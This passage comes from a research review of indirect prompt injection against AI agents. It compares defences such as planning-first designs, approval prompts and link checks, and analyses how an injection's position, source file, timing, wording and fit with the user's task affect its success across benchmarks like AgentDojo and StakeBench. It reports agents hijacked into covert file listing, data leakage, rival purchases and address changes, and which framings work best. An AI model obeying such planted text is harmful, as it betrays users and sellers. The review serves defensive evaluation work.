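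Other measurements also show a substantial loss in task completion. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of up to 30% on AgentDojo for designs that use information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where it can go. *SPA* (2026) reports a less favourable result for a planning-first agent. Adding information-flow control cut attack success on AgentDojo from 0.4% to 0.0%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Against the attacks in that benchmark, the small security gain did not justify the drop in completed tasks. The trade-off could be better where attackers target the data an agent uses instead of its choice of actions.

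These figures are hard to reconcile with *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a review that describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's. That may be true for simple tasks whose steps are known in advance, but it overstates CaMeL's performance on agent work in general.

Computer use is the hardest case, because ordinary agents look at the screen before every click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) handled this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* by having the planner write out alternatives beforehand, such as what to do if a cookie banner appears. A separate model looks at the screen and reports which condition holds. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The best result retained 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark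 of everyday computer tasks. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because a complete plan helped them stay on task. Content on the screen can still cause the separate model to report the wrong condition, so the design limits the agent to planned actions but doesn't guarantee that it picks the right one.

Writing the plan first also lets the harness check it before anything happens. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only on reaching that step, perhaps after a long analysis. Their extension checks every path through the plan at the start and returns any that break the rule to the planner for repair.

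### Asking the user

Most commercial agents use a simpler check and ask the user before doing anything important. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for instance, can read files without permission but needs approval for other tool calls.

Kolluri and colleagues therefore argue that evaluations of secure designs should count the human approvals an agent needs as well as the tasks it completes. Comparisons usually count every task an unprotected agent completes, as if a person were available to approve each risky action, but assume the protected agent gets no human help. On AgentDojo, a basic form of information-flow control reduced approvals by up to a third without lowering the share of completed tasks, because the harness could establish that many actions were safe. Their own agent, which takes the security policies into account when planning, cut approvals by up to almost half compared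 with an earlier secure design.

The agent asks for fewer approvals partly because the user can approve a whole document rather than each action that follows from it. If an email contains ten legitimate tasks, the agent asks once instead of ten times. That one approval matters more, because the agent then treats everything in the email as trusted. The researchers counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed the user would say yes, so the results don't show whether people would notice a hostile email.

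Fewer confirmation prompts may also make each one more useful. AINews' *How OpenAI prevents URL-based data exfiltration in ChatGPT AI agents* points out that users who often see false warnings learn to click through them without thinking. A confirmation step can stop an injection only if the user understands what the action would do, which is difficult when an outgoing message looks ordinary.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google protects its suite of office applications by combining user confirmation with fixed rules that clean web addresses and limit which tools an agent may use in sequence. A central policy engine controls all three defenses, so Google can respond to a new attack by changing a setting, which is faster than retraining a model. Google also uses classifiers and defensive instructions, and trains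 Gemini itself to resist these attacks.

Google tests these layers by simulating attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs, with a given defence switched on and then off. This is a good way to measure how much each layer contributes, but Gavish's post only describes the protections and gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell from it how well they work.

### Limiting what can leave

Even if every earlier step has failed to stop the attack and the assistant is about to send the user's messages to the outside address, the harness can still block the transfer.

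OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie successfully, so the company caps the refunds. OpenAI applies the same idea to agents by looking for a source (a way for an outsider to influence the agent) and a sink (an ability that becomes dangerous under that influence). Blocking either one prevents the harm. OpenAI considers sources harder to block, because recognising a well-disguised injection is as difficult as recognising a lie, often without the necessary background.

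Web addresses are an important sink, as EchoLeak showed. A site receives the full address requested, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that sites commonly log it. Useful links also send small amounts of information. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a car search link that reveals to the search service that the user lives in London.

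According to AINews, OpenAI checks whether the exact address already exists publicly on the web, independently of the user's conversation, rather than whether the site is reputable. An address that is already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so ChatGPT can load it automatically. If the check finds that information from the conversation would go to a third party, OpenAI either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the agent try another way. Showing the information gives the user something more specific to judge than a general warning would.

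OpenAI says that in most known cases the attack fails earlier because the model refuses. It gives no figures for the refusals or the link check, so it is unknown how much the model and the harness each contribute in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presents an optional setting that lets users at higher risk give up some functionality for more protection, along with labels on features that may add risk. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes how the setting limits outgoing network requests and disables or restricts many tools that connect to outside services. These limits should prevent some data theft however persuasive the injection is, but they are not aimed at stopping an injection from distorting answers.

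### Does the model matter less than its privileges?

Security specialists often advise companies to worry less about which model an agent uses and more about what the agent is allowed to do. In the Opus 4.6 system card, the narrow coding setting was the safest and the broad graphical one the most dangerous, but the two settings faced different attackers. The comparison therefore doesn't support the specialists' advice, although VentureBeat cites it as evidence.

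The MultiAgentDojo results are a better test, and they suggest that the choice of model matters more than the advice implies. With an ordinary harness, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time. Adding CaMeL to each agent reduced this to 0.5%, while keeping the ordinary harness and switching to GPT-5.5 reduced it to zero. Either change would have removed nearly all of the measured risk, but switching models would have avoided CaMeL's restrictions on what the agent can do.

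A stronger reason to limit an agent's privileges is that the protection lasts. A model's resistance can collapse against a better attacker, but an agent with no means of sending data out can't leak it, whatever the injected text or the model. When the harness does leave a way out, a stronger model doesn't always help. VentureBeat describes a demonstration by PromptArmor in which planted text made Claude Cowork leak confidential files. The attack worked with both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

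But an operator can't remove the privileges that a job requires. An email assistant has to read private messages and send mail, so its safety depends partly on the model's judgement and partly on checks that can tell a legitimate message from a hostile one. StakeBench, a benchmark covered in a later section, found that the effect of the agent harness also depends on which model it runs. A success rate measured in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to the same model in another.

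Privileges matter least when the attacker only wants to influence what the model writes, as with hidden text in a CV. In the hotel example, CaMeL would keep the user's messages private, but a hotel could still reach the top of the shortlist if its page misled the quarantined model.

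## Does it matter where the injected text sits?

People who say that position matters may mean any of three things. In the hotel example, they could mean where the planted instruction sits on the hotel's web page, where that page sits in the model's context, or how far into the job the agent opens it. These overlap, because text at the end of the newest tool result is also the last thing in the context until the agent takes another step.

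Position within a document has a fairly small effect in most tests, and the direction of the effect varies. The type of document matters more. The step of the task at which the injected text appears can matter a great deal, mainly because many agents finish before they reach it.

### Top, middle or bottom of a document

In early tests, injected instructions worked best at the end of the outside content. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) found that the beginning was next best and the middle worst, and suggested that this was because training examples usually put the instruction last. Attacks on GPT-4 also succeeded more often when nothing came after the document. The success rate was 39% for summaries, where the document ended the prompt, and 15% to 35% for questions about emails, web pages and tables, where the user's question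 came last. *AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, likewise found that injections succeeded most often at the end of a tool's output.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test in *Where You Inject Matters*. They put the same instruction at the start, middle or end of a file, message or page, and counted only the runs in which the agent read it.

| Tasks | Model | Start | Middle | End |
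|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Office workflow | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that injected text is consistently more effective at the end. That overstates the coding result, where the start and end differ by 0.4 percentage points. The largest gap was for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found that attacks worked better in the later fields of a tool's response, though they tested only one attack strategy this way.

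*Hidden in Memory* (2026) found the opposite for attacks that try to plant something in an agent's long-term memory. On one of its two measures, attacks on Kimi K2.6 succeeded 6% of the time at the beginning of a document and 3% at the end, but 53% to 61% of the time at three positions in between. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern much more weakly, with 3% and 4% at the edges and 7% to 8% in between. All of these runs used an adaptive attack and a defence that marks outside text. A model may more easily dismiss an instruction right next to the marked boundary, in which case the pattern comes mostly from the defence and may not hold for documents in general.

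An operator therefore can't save effort by checking only the end of each document. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) found that detectors trained on injections in one position did much worse on injections elsewhere, especially when the training injections were all at the beginning or all at the end.

### The type of document

GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction 2.6 times as often when it was placed in a project's README or to-do file as when placed in a code or data file. It obeyed an instruction to make a covert list of the project's files 86% of the time when the instruction was in the README, 61% in the to-do file, 30% in data files and 19% in code. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect because agents behave as if they trusted some parts of their surroundings more than others.

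It makes sense for an agent to take a README more seriously, because such files normally contain instructions for working on a project. But the experiment may exaggerate the difference, because each coding task began with a request to skim the relevant files, including any setup notes, requirements or documentation. The user had therefore given these files some authority, much as in Andrews's test of web headers.

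The requested action mattered even more than which file held the injected text. GPT-5.4 followed injected instructions in the README 86% of the time when they were to list files, 17% of the time when they were to copy the system's account file, and never when they were to delete that file.

Susceptibility to each source also varied by model. GPT-4o was most susceptible to web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to shared documents and calendar entries. In the coding tasks, Gemini opened the README and to-do files in fewer than 5% of runs, compared with 77% to 88% for code and data files. It often followed the injected text in those two files when it read them, but an attack placed there would usually have gone unread. On the web, Khodayari and colleagues found about half of the planted text in response headers, which the harness may remove before the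 model reads them.

Even within a single web page, some sections are more dangerous than others. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that, in a simulated professional network, nearly all successful injections against Llama 4 Maverick came from the "About" section of a profile. Across three open models, the success rate for injections in that section rose from 52% to 59% when the user directed the agent there. For the other sections, such directions made little difference or lowered the rate.

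Position could make little difference for the most resistant models because attacks on them rarely succeeded at all. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded at most 0.6% of the time in any of the three domains, and attacks on Claude Opus 5 at most 2.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the same injected text in about two thirds of the coding and workflow runs. However, the tests used a fixed template rather than an adaptive attack.

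### Does the last text always win?

In tests where both the original task and the injected text come from the user, the injection is more effective at the end of the prompt, but most of its effect remains when it is placed earlier. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added a distracting task to the user's prompt and measured how far accuracy fell. The average drop was 60.4% with the distraction at the end, 52.5% in the middle and 48.7% at the start. These results give some support to the common belief that a model obeys whatever it read last.

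Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested the belief most directly in *Position, Role or Label?*. They gave models short, incompatible instructions, such as two different styles for naming the fields in a file. They kept the wording fixed while changing the order, the sender and whether the instructions were in the same message. Fourteen open-weight models, most of them tested with reasoning both on and off, produced almost 1.9 million replies. The table shows the range across models in each family, counting only replies that followed one of the instructions.

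| Result | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later line wins, between user, tool and memory messages | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| Developer's line wins when it comes first | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| First of two lines in the same message wins | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |

The belief that models follow later instructions over earlier ones describes Qwen 3 fairly well when the instructions come in separate messages. It hardly describes gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to rank developer instructions above the user's. Within a single message, it is wrong for all 14 models, since they usually followed the first line.

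That last result conflicts with *ConInstruct* (2025), which put two conflicting requirements into one instruction and found that models more often satisfied the later one. ConInstruct used instructions with several requirements and had GPT-4o judge the answers, while Laddha and colleagues mostly used single lines and scored them with code. Either difference could explain the disagreement, as could the choice of models.

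These were also disagreements between harmless instructions, where nothing in particular suggests an attack. In an actual injection, an agent usually reads the tool result just before it acts, so text at the end of that result is often the last thing in its context. If models always followed the last instruction, nearly all such injections would succeed. A third of the injected instructions GPT-5.6 read were at the end of their source, but it followed fewer than 1 in 100 overall.

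The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text. That result counts against the belief, which also implies that sandwiching should be a good defence because the user's request comes last.

The apparent source of an injected instruction can matter more than how late it appears. Guo and colleagues tested an instruction to copy the system's account file. GPT-5.4 followed it every time when it was in the user's prompt or a tool's description, but 17% of the time when it was in the README. A tool's description normally reaches the model before any file does, so the earlier text had more influence here. This is a particular concern for people who install add-ons written by strangers, since the add-on's author writes the description.

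*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found a similar pattern when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to judge another agent's failures. A misleading hint that seemed to come from an expert had 77% of its maximum possible effect when placed in the system prompt, 66% in a final user message and 43% in one of the agent's own turns.

Developers can't assume that a rule is safe because it is in the system message. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, Laddha and colleagues found that the developer's rule prevailed over a competing instruction less often in the system message than as labelled text in a user message. The gap appeared in every configuration they tested and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. Rules in the system message were also beside the tool definitions, so the system role itself may not be the cause.

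### Recognising an instruction without acting on it

Ye and colleagues explained prompt injection as a model's confusion about who is speaking. A study of model internals suggests this explanation is incomplete, because a model can register text as an instruction at a stage where that doesn't affect what it does next.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, gave models the same command in two roles, as a request to carry out and as part of a note to summarise. They trained classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal state. In the hardest test, they reversed the link between role and quotation marks, so a classifier relying on formatting would fail. Given Qwen 2.5 7B's internal states for one command of each kind, the classifier still identified which was which 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

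They then edited the model's internal state to see whether its behaviour changed. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the edit can be made at any of them. They used 100 pairs of requests, each with one for a weather tool and one for a calculator, and copied the part of the state associated with role from one request to the other. At layers 8, 12 and 16, this never changed which tool the model chose. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of pairs. Copying everything except that part changed the choice in only 4% to 7% of pairs.

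The classifiers could detect the role before these edits had much effect, so detecting an instruction doesn't show that the model is about to obey it. The experiment is limited, however, because the paired requests also called for different tools. The edit shows that changing this part of the state affects the choice, but not that an unedited model uses it to decide.

Yu and colleagues compared runs in which Qwen was hijacked with runs in which it resisted, and used the difference to design an edit. They tried it on 96 other AgentDojo runs. In actual attacks, the edit's position in the context was crucial.

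| Where they edited the model's state | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No edit | 84.4% |
| Last token before the next action | 31.3% |
| The injected text | 28.1% |
| A random token in the context | 83.3% |

The effect was weaker in long tasks. With a single token edited at a later layer, attacks succeeded in 25% of one-step runs but 84% of runs with three or more steps. Injected text covers many tokens and stays in the context between tool calls, so the model may pick up the instruction again from an unedited token. Editing the whole tool result at that layer lowered the overall success rate from 54% to 32%.

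An edit to the model's internal state based only on the difference between instructions and data barely changed the attack success rate on a separate set of Slack tasks. An edit learned from Slack attacks reduced the rate from 34.6% to 21.2%, but edits learned in one setting seldom worked in another. On Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed edit didn't reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Operators of closed models can't use this method because they can't access the model's internal state.

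### The step at which the agent meets the text

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) studied how the timing of an injection affects its success. The test had 20 scenarios, such as summarising a financial report or checking a calendar, each with a planned sequence of three tools. Rashidi added an injection to the result of one tool at a time and counted a success if the agent then used the attacker's address, file path or other target in an action. With GPT-4o mini, the success rate fell from 60% at the first tool step to 0% at the fourth and fifth.

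Much of that fall occurs because the agent never reaches the injected text, not because it resists it. For example, an agent that answers a calendar question after one lookup never receives text planted in the second tool's result. The last column below counts only the runs that reached the text.

| Tool step | Success, all 20 runs | Runs that reached the text | Runs that followed it | Success after reaching it |
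|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| 2 | 20% | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 3 | 10% | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 0% | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

If the agent had followed the injected text two thirds of the time it encountered it at every step, as it did at the first, the success rate would still have fallen to 23% at steps two and three, 13% at step four and 3% at step five. The agent's failure to reach the text therefore explains about 37 of the 40 percentage points lost between steps one and two, and 37 of the 50 lost between steps one and three. Steps four and five are outside the planned tasks, so an agent reached them only if it made extra tool calls.

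The remaining decline may occur because agents become harder to distract once they are well into a task. Rashidi proposes this explanation among others, including that runs that reach a third tool involve different kinds of task. There are too few runs to decide between these explanations. If the step made no difference, a gap as wide as 12 of 18 versus 2 of 7 would still arise by chance nearly one time in five. Combining steps two to five gives 6 of 19, which is borderline, and those runs reuse the same 20 scenarios. The counts are also approximate, because Rashidi inferred whether an agent had reached the injected text from the number of tool calls. In five combinations of scenario and step, a bug stopped the harness from delivering the text.

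Larger tests are also inconclusive. Guo and colleagues took one workflow task with four sources and had GPT-5.4 read them in all 24 possible orders, for 1,440 runs. Among runs that read the injection, it succeeded 6.8% of the time when its source came first, 3.5% when it came second, 5.4% when third and 4.9% when fourth. The margins of error overlap, so there is little sign that order matters once the agent has read the text. But the same researchers found a success rate of 23.8% in short coding tasks and 10.7% in the longest ones, which is consistent with the idea that an agent with more work to do is harder to distract.

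Mou and colleagues found that attacks worked better when the agent encountered them earlier. But the earlier attacks also altered a different piece of data, so timing may not be the whole cause. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), which tested agents that work from screenshots, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late injections and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, to early ones. StakeBench, which the next section covers, also tests timing.

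Rashidi recommends checking at least the first tool result, because 12 of the 18 successes happened there. That share depends on how quickly these tasks ended. In the four scenarios that involved finding and reading a file, injections succeeded three times at step two and twice at step one. An operator whose agents do long jobs would miss many attacks by checking only the first result.

Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the planted action. With the injected text at step one, it called no tools in 9 of the 20 runs, so it can't have seen the text, and it didn't follow the injected instruction in the other 11. This is clearly better than GPT-4o mini's record, but with 11 runs, Haiku's true rate of following the injection could still be as high as 24%. The zeros at later steps are very weak evidence, because Haiku made more than one tool call in only 18 of its 120 runs.

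The paper is inconsistent about whether limiting the number of turns protects an agent. In its results table, attacks at step one succeed 60% of the time with a limit of three turns, 60% with five and 65% with seven, and Rashidi concludes that the limit makes no difference. But a diagram in the paper gives 10% for three turns and describes that limit as blocking attacks. The 10% may be a mistake, since it matches the table's figure for step three.

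Rashidi also varied the tone of the injection at step one with GPT-4o mini. It succeeded in 25% of runs as a plain request, 55% as a helpful suggestion, 60% when it claimed authority and 75% when it assigned the agent a new role. The paper reports no significant difference between any two styles, but Rashidi compared each one only with the claim of authority. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.004 for the widest gap, between the new role (15 successes in 20) and the plain request (5 in 20). Tone therefore probably mattered for this model, although the three styles added to the claim of authority used only one template each, and another plain request might have done better or worse.

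## Does wording matter more than fit with the user's task?

One explanation for why some injections work is semantic closeness, the idea that an injection succeeds when its goal resembles what the user has already asked for. On this view, a shopping agent looking for a tent might accept a different tent but refuse to publish the user's address, however the attacker worded the request. Many people instead attribute success to a clever phrase that takes over whichever model reads it.

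Good evidence supports both wording and fit as explanations. In an experiment designed to test fit, attacks succeeded more than twice as often when the attacker and the user wanted the agent to buy the same kind of product. In another experiment, which kept the attacker's goal the same, changes in wording moved the success rate from under 5% to over 95%.

### A shop with planted reviews

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested closeness to the user's task with StakeBench, a benchmark set in a simulated online shop. In its indirect attacks, the attacker can change only what an ordinary reviewer or seller could, such as reviews, ratings and product details. The benchmark has 13 templates for indirect attacks and 9 for direct ones, each covering 12 product categories, for a total of 264 cases. The researchers ran each case three times on each of four combinations of browser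 agent and model, for 3,168 runs, including 1,872 indirect attacks.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action. GPT-5 judged the runs and agreed with human reviewers about attack success 90.66% of the time. It was also one of the two models tested, which may have introduced bias.

| Agent | Model | Indirect attack succeeded | User task disrupted | Erratic behaviour, such as looping |
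|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% | 3.85% |
| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% | 9.83% |
| BrowserUse | GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% | 4.91% |
| BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% | 28.85% |

NanoBrowser divides the work between a planner and a navigator, while BrowserUse runs a single loop. Averaged over GPT-5 and Gemini, attacks succeeded almost equally often on the two agents. But switching from GPT-5 to Gemini raised the success rate by 27 percentage points on NanoBrowser and by less than one point on BrowserUse. Comparing the models on only one agent would therefore have given a badly wrong estimate of the difference on the other.

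These rates are far higher than the 1.6% for text found on real web pages, partly because Wang and colleagues chose their templates from a much larger set after trial runs with other models. The rates apply to attacks that agents can carry out reliably, not to the average dishonest review.

The averages also mask results that were mostly near the extremes. With GPT-5, 20 of the 26 combinations of agent and indirect template succeeded either less than 10% or more than 80% of the time. Planted reviews got GPT-5 to give a biased product assessment every time and to buy a rival product in 83% to 100% of runs, but never to publish the user's personal details. This fits the closeness explanation, since the user had asked for a purchase, not a disclosure. But publishing someone's address is also more obviously harmful than buying a rival product, and GPT-5 may have refused for that reason.

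The results for two other templates are harder to explain by closeness to the user's task. Both tried to change the delivery address but gave different false reasons. On BrowserUse with GPT-5, one succeeded in 3% of runs and the other in 89%. With Gemini, both succeeded more than 80% of the time on either agent. Since the goal was essentially the same, the stated reason probably had a large effect on GPT-5's results, although the user's request may also have differed between the two templates.

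### Similar products and unrelated goals

For the similarity test, Wang and colleagues took one of the templates that steer a purchase and changed what the attacker wanted.

| Agent | Attacker's goal | Attack succeeded | User task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserUse | Buy a product of the same kind | 70.8% | 12.5% |
| BrowserUse | Buy a product of another kind | 30.6% | 9.7% |
| BrowserUse | Something other than a purchase | 5.6% | 27.8% |
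| NanoBrowser | Buy a product of the same kind | 79.2% | 8.3% |
| NanoBrowser | Buy a product of another kind | 27.8% | 12.5% |
| NanoBrowser | Something other than a purchase | 27.8% | 48.6% |

Both agents were much more likely to buy a product of the same kind as the one the user asked for than a product of another kind. Attacks whose goal didn't involve buying anything succeeded even less often on BrowserUse, but this further change made no difference on NanoBrowser. Unrelated goals disrupted the user's own task more on both agents. On NanoBrowser, they disrupted it in almost half of the runs, even though most of the attacks failed.

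The test has a confound. The user's request allowed the agent to buy a different item if the reviews recommended one, which covered a substitute of the same kind but probably not another kind of product. The agents may have been responding to how much the user had allowed rather than to how similar the two products were.

A separate test on a purchase template suggests that the user's request matters. The planted review stayed the same while the request varied. The attack succeeded 77.8% of the time with the full request, 66.0% without the permission to pay using the account's saved details, and 61.1% without the sentence that added time pressure. Neither change clearly removed the permission to buy a substitute, so the most direct test of this explanation is still missing.

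Agents can also compare a planted review with the information around it. Wang and colleagues changed only the star rating on a malicious negative review. Against GPT-5, the attack succeeded in 55.6% of runs when a low rating matched the text, but in only 19.4% when a high rating contradicted it. Against Gemini, it succeeded in 86.1% of runs with either rating. Checking the rating against the text offers little protection in practice because whoever writes the review also chooses the rating, but this is another case in which identical wording had very different effects.

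### Why competent agents may meet more injections

In the timing test, BrowserUse started at different points in a shopping task. The attack succeeded 70.8% of the time when the agent had to complete the whole task from the shop's home page, and 97.2% of the time when the agent started at the injected text.

After inspecting the runs, Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to agents that failed before reaching the injection. They don't think starting at the text made the agent more likely to follow it. If the agent followed the injection 97.2% of the time when it reached it, about 73% of the full-length runs must have gotten that far. A more competent agent that reached the injection in 95% of runs and followed it at the same rate would be hijacked in about 92% of them.

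So an agent that gets better at navigating websites can become easier to attack even if its judgement stays the same. A better model may also resist more of the injected instructions it reads, so success rates won't necessarily rise. But a low attack success rate for a clumsy agent is weak evidence of how the agent would behave after an upgrade.

The agent's incompetence probably doesn't explain all the failed attacks. BrowserUse had the same 70.8% rate in the similarity test, where at least 17% of the runs ended with an acceptable purchase and no successful attack. In those runs the agent may have skipped the reviews, or read the planted one and ignored it.

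### Attack success and the user's task

Most benchmarks report only whether the attack worked. StakeBench also records whether the user's task survived, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | User task survives | User task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack fails** | Robust behaviour | Misaligned disruption |
| **Attack succeeds** | Stealthy parasitism | Compounded failure |

In misaligned disruption, the attacker gains nothing, but the user still loses, for example when the agent abandons a purchase after reading a planted warning. One example of compounded failure is an agent placing three orders instead of one. In stealthy parasitism, the agent completes the user's task and also does what the attacker wanted.

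When the attacker's goal is close to the user's, the attack tends to succeed while the user's task is still completed, an outcome called stealthy parasitism. In most runs where the attacker wanted the agent to buy a product of the same kind, the attack succeeded and the agent completed a purchase. Attacks against the user succeeded about half the time on both agents but disrupted only 19% of tasks. Attacks against sellers, such as posting an unfair rating or cancelling an order, succeeded 57% to 60% of the time and disrupted 35% to 39% of tasks.

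The scoring rules contribute to this pattern. Since the user had accepted a substitute in advance, buying the attacker's product didn't count as disrupting the task, even if the user ended up with an inferior tent. The agents also disrupted some tasks without any attack. On a sample of 60 cases, the disruption rate was 16 to 27 percentage points higher with an attack than without one, so only that difference can be attributed to the planted text.

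### When is a false statement an injection?

One StakeBench template relies on claims that a rival product is better. If the user has asked the agent to rely on reviews, it isn't obvious that a review making such a claim is an injection rather than an ordinary lie.

The benchmark in *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), developed at Amazon, defines an injection by its source's authority instead of its wording. Planted content is an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. A false statement about something the source does have the right to determine is misinformation.

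Suppose a buyer disputes a purchase, and the user tells the agent to base the refund on the shop's order record. The record lists an authorised refund of $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence they submit. That claim is an injection because the buyer doesn't get to set the amount. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave for the refund request, a false reason would be misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

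This definition is broader than the usual one because it covers false claims that contain no instruction. It also classifies hidden text in CVs differently from a test based on wording. An invented job is a lie but not an injection, because applicants are entitled to describe their own experience. A false notice that the employer has relaxed its requirements is an injection, even if it is phrased as information, because only the employer is entitled to change them.

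Prompt injection and misinformation need different remedies. An agent can reject an injection by noticing that the source has no authority to instruct it, but it usually needs independent evidence to catch misinformation. The StakeBench review that praises a rival product is closer to misinformation, and it succeeded in 53% to 89% of runs.

But authority can be hard to judge. Two reviewers who checked 111 draft cases for the benchmark agreed less often about authority (84.7%) than about whether the attacker controlled the text (92.8%) or whether accepting it would cause harm (98.2%). Authority is easier to judge in the final 90 cases than in many real ones, because the user says in each request which source settles the question.

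### Different claims with the same harmful result

All of the benchmark's attacks are task tampering, in which the attacker corrupts the agent's current task instead of giving the agent a new one. For example, the agent still resolves a dispute but pays the wrong amount. The cases come from three settings: a company's office software, an open-source code project and a marketplace that handles disputes.

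Within each case, Zhang and colleagues kept the user's task, the attacker, the location of the text and the harmful result the same. They changed only what the planted text misrepresented, and wrote up to three versions of each kind of misrepresentation to reduce the influence of any particular phrasing. The table shows average success rates for five models. The filter, part of a defence called DRIFT, uses a language model to find and remove suspicious text.

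| What the planted text targets | No defence | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| The goal (a direct request for the harmful result) | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for making the decision | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences of an action | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a figure or record | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% |
| Several of these at once | 21.8% | 14.0% |

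The clearest difference in the undefended column is that false rules outperformed direct requests, the kind of attack most benchmarks use, by 6.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.4). Most of the other differences in that column are within the margin of error. The advantage of false rules is consistent with the CV experiments, in which false notices about the job requirements usually worked better than instructions to the screener.

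No single kind of claim worked best in every setting. In the office setting, direct requests succeeded 19.2% of the time and false facts 10.7%. In the marketplace, false facts succeeded more often, at 17.4% compared with 8.0% for direct requests.

These attacks fit the user's task about as closely as an attack can, yet their average success rate without a defence was only 17.0%, well below StakeBench's rates. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differ, but one likely reason for the low rate is that the user's request told the agent where to find the correct answer. When GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly rejected the planted text, they cited that source about 99% of the time. A close fit seems more dangerous when the user leaves the decision open than when the agent has a trusted record to check.

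### How much wording can do

The strongest evidence that wording matters comes from *Hidden in Memory*, which tested attempts to plant something in an agent's long-term memory. It combined five styles of wording with four ways of structuring the text, across 1,800 runs. The structure made little difference. Depending on the style, the success rate ranged from 3.3% to 95.8% on Kimi K2.6, from 2.5% to 97.5% on GPT-5.4, and from 0% to 24.2% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

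Styles that made an explicit request worked, while minimal or indirect ones failed. A model can't carry out a request it doesn't recognise as one, so explicit requests may work partly because they are clear rather than persuasive. Plain requests did about as well as urgent ones, so the results don't support the idea of a secret phrase. Tone also seemed to matter for GPT-4o mini in Rashidi's framing test.

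Wording had a more moderate effect in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (TRAP), which tested whether six models would click on a planted button or link while working on copies of popular websites. The benchmark combined 18 user tasks with five manipulation methods and seven persuasion principles, for 630 attacks per model. Attacks succeeded in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25%.

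Commands to ignore earlier instructions accounted for 110 of those successes, the fewest of the five methods. Each method had 756 runs, so these commands worked about 15% of the time, compared with 31% for the best method. Success rates varied more by model, as they had in the Arena, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

*ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied injections that claim urgency. The attacker has read an earlier, harmless conversation between the user and the agent, and can mention details from it in a single planted message. On AgentDojo, the urgent version had a success rate 14.9 percentage points higher than a message with neither urgency nor such details. With only 74 matched cases, the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 28.4 points. Stressing importance or consequences made almost no difference on AgentDojo. On InjecAgent, an older and less realistic benchmark,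 all three approaches raised the rate by 40 to 47 points.

Another test on AgentDojo separated the effect of the rewriting from the effect of the detail.

| | No detail from the conversation | Detail from the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Original message** | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| **Rewritten message** | 38.0% | 44.6% |

Rewriting added 13 to 15 percentage points, while including a detail from the earlier conversations added 5 to 7. Wording therefore had the larger effect, although Han and colleagues don't report the number of cases or a margin of error for this test. The test also doesn't measure fit with the user's task. The researchers created the earlier conversations without reference to the benchmark's tasks, so a true detail could be unrelated to the user's current request.

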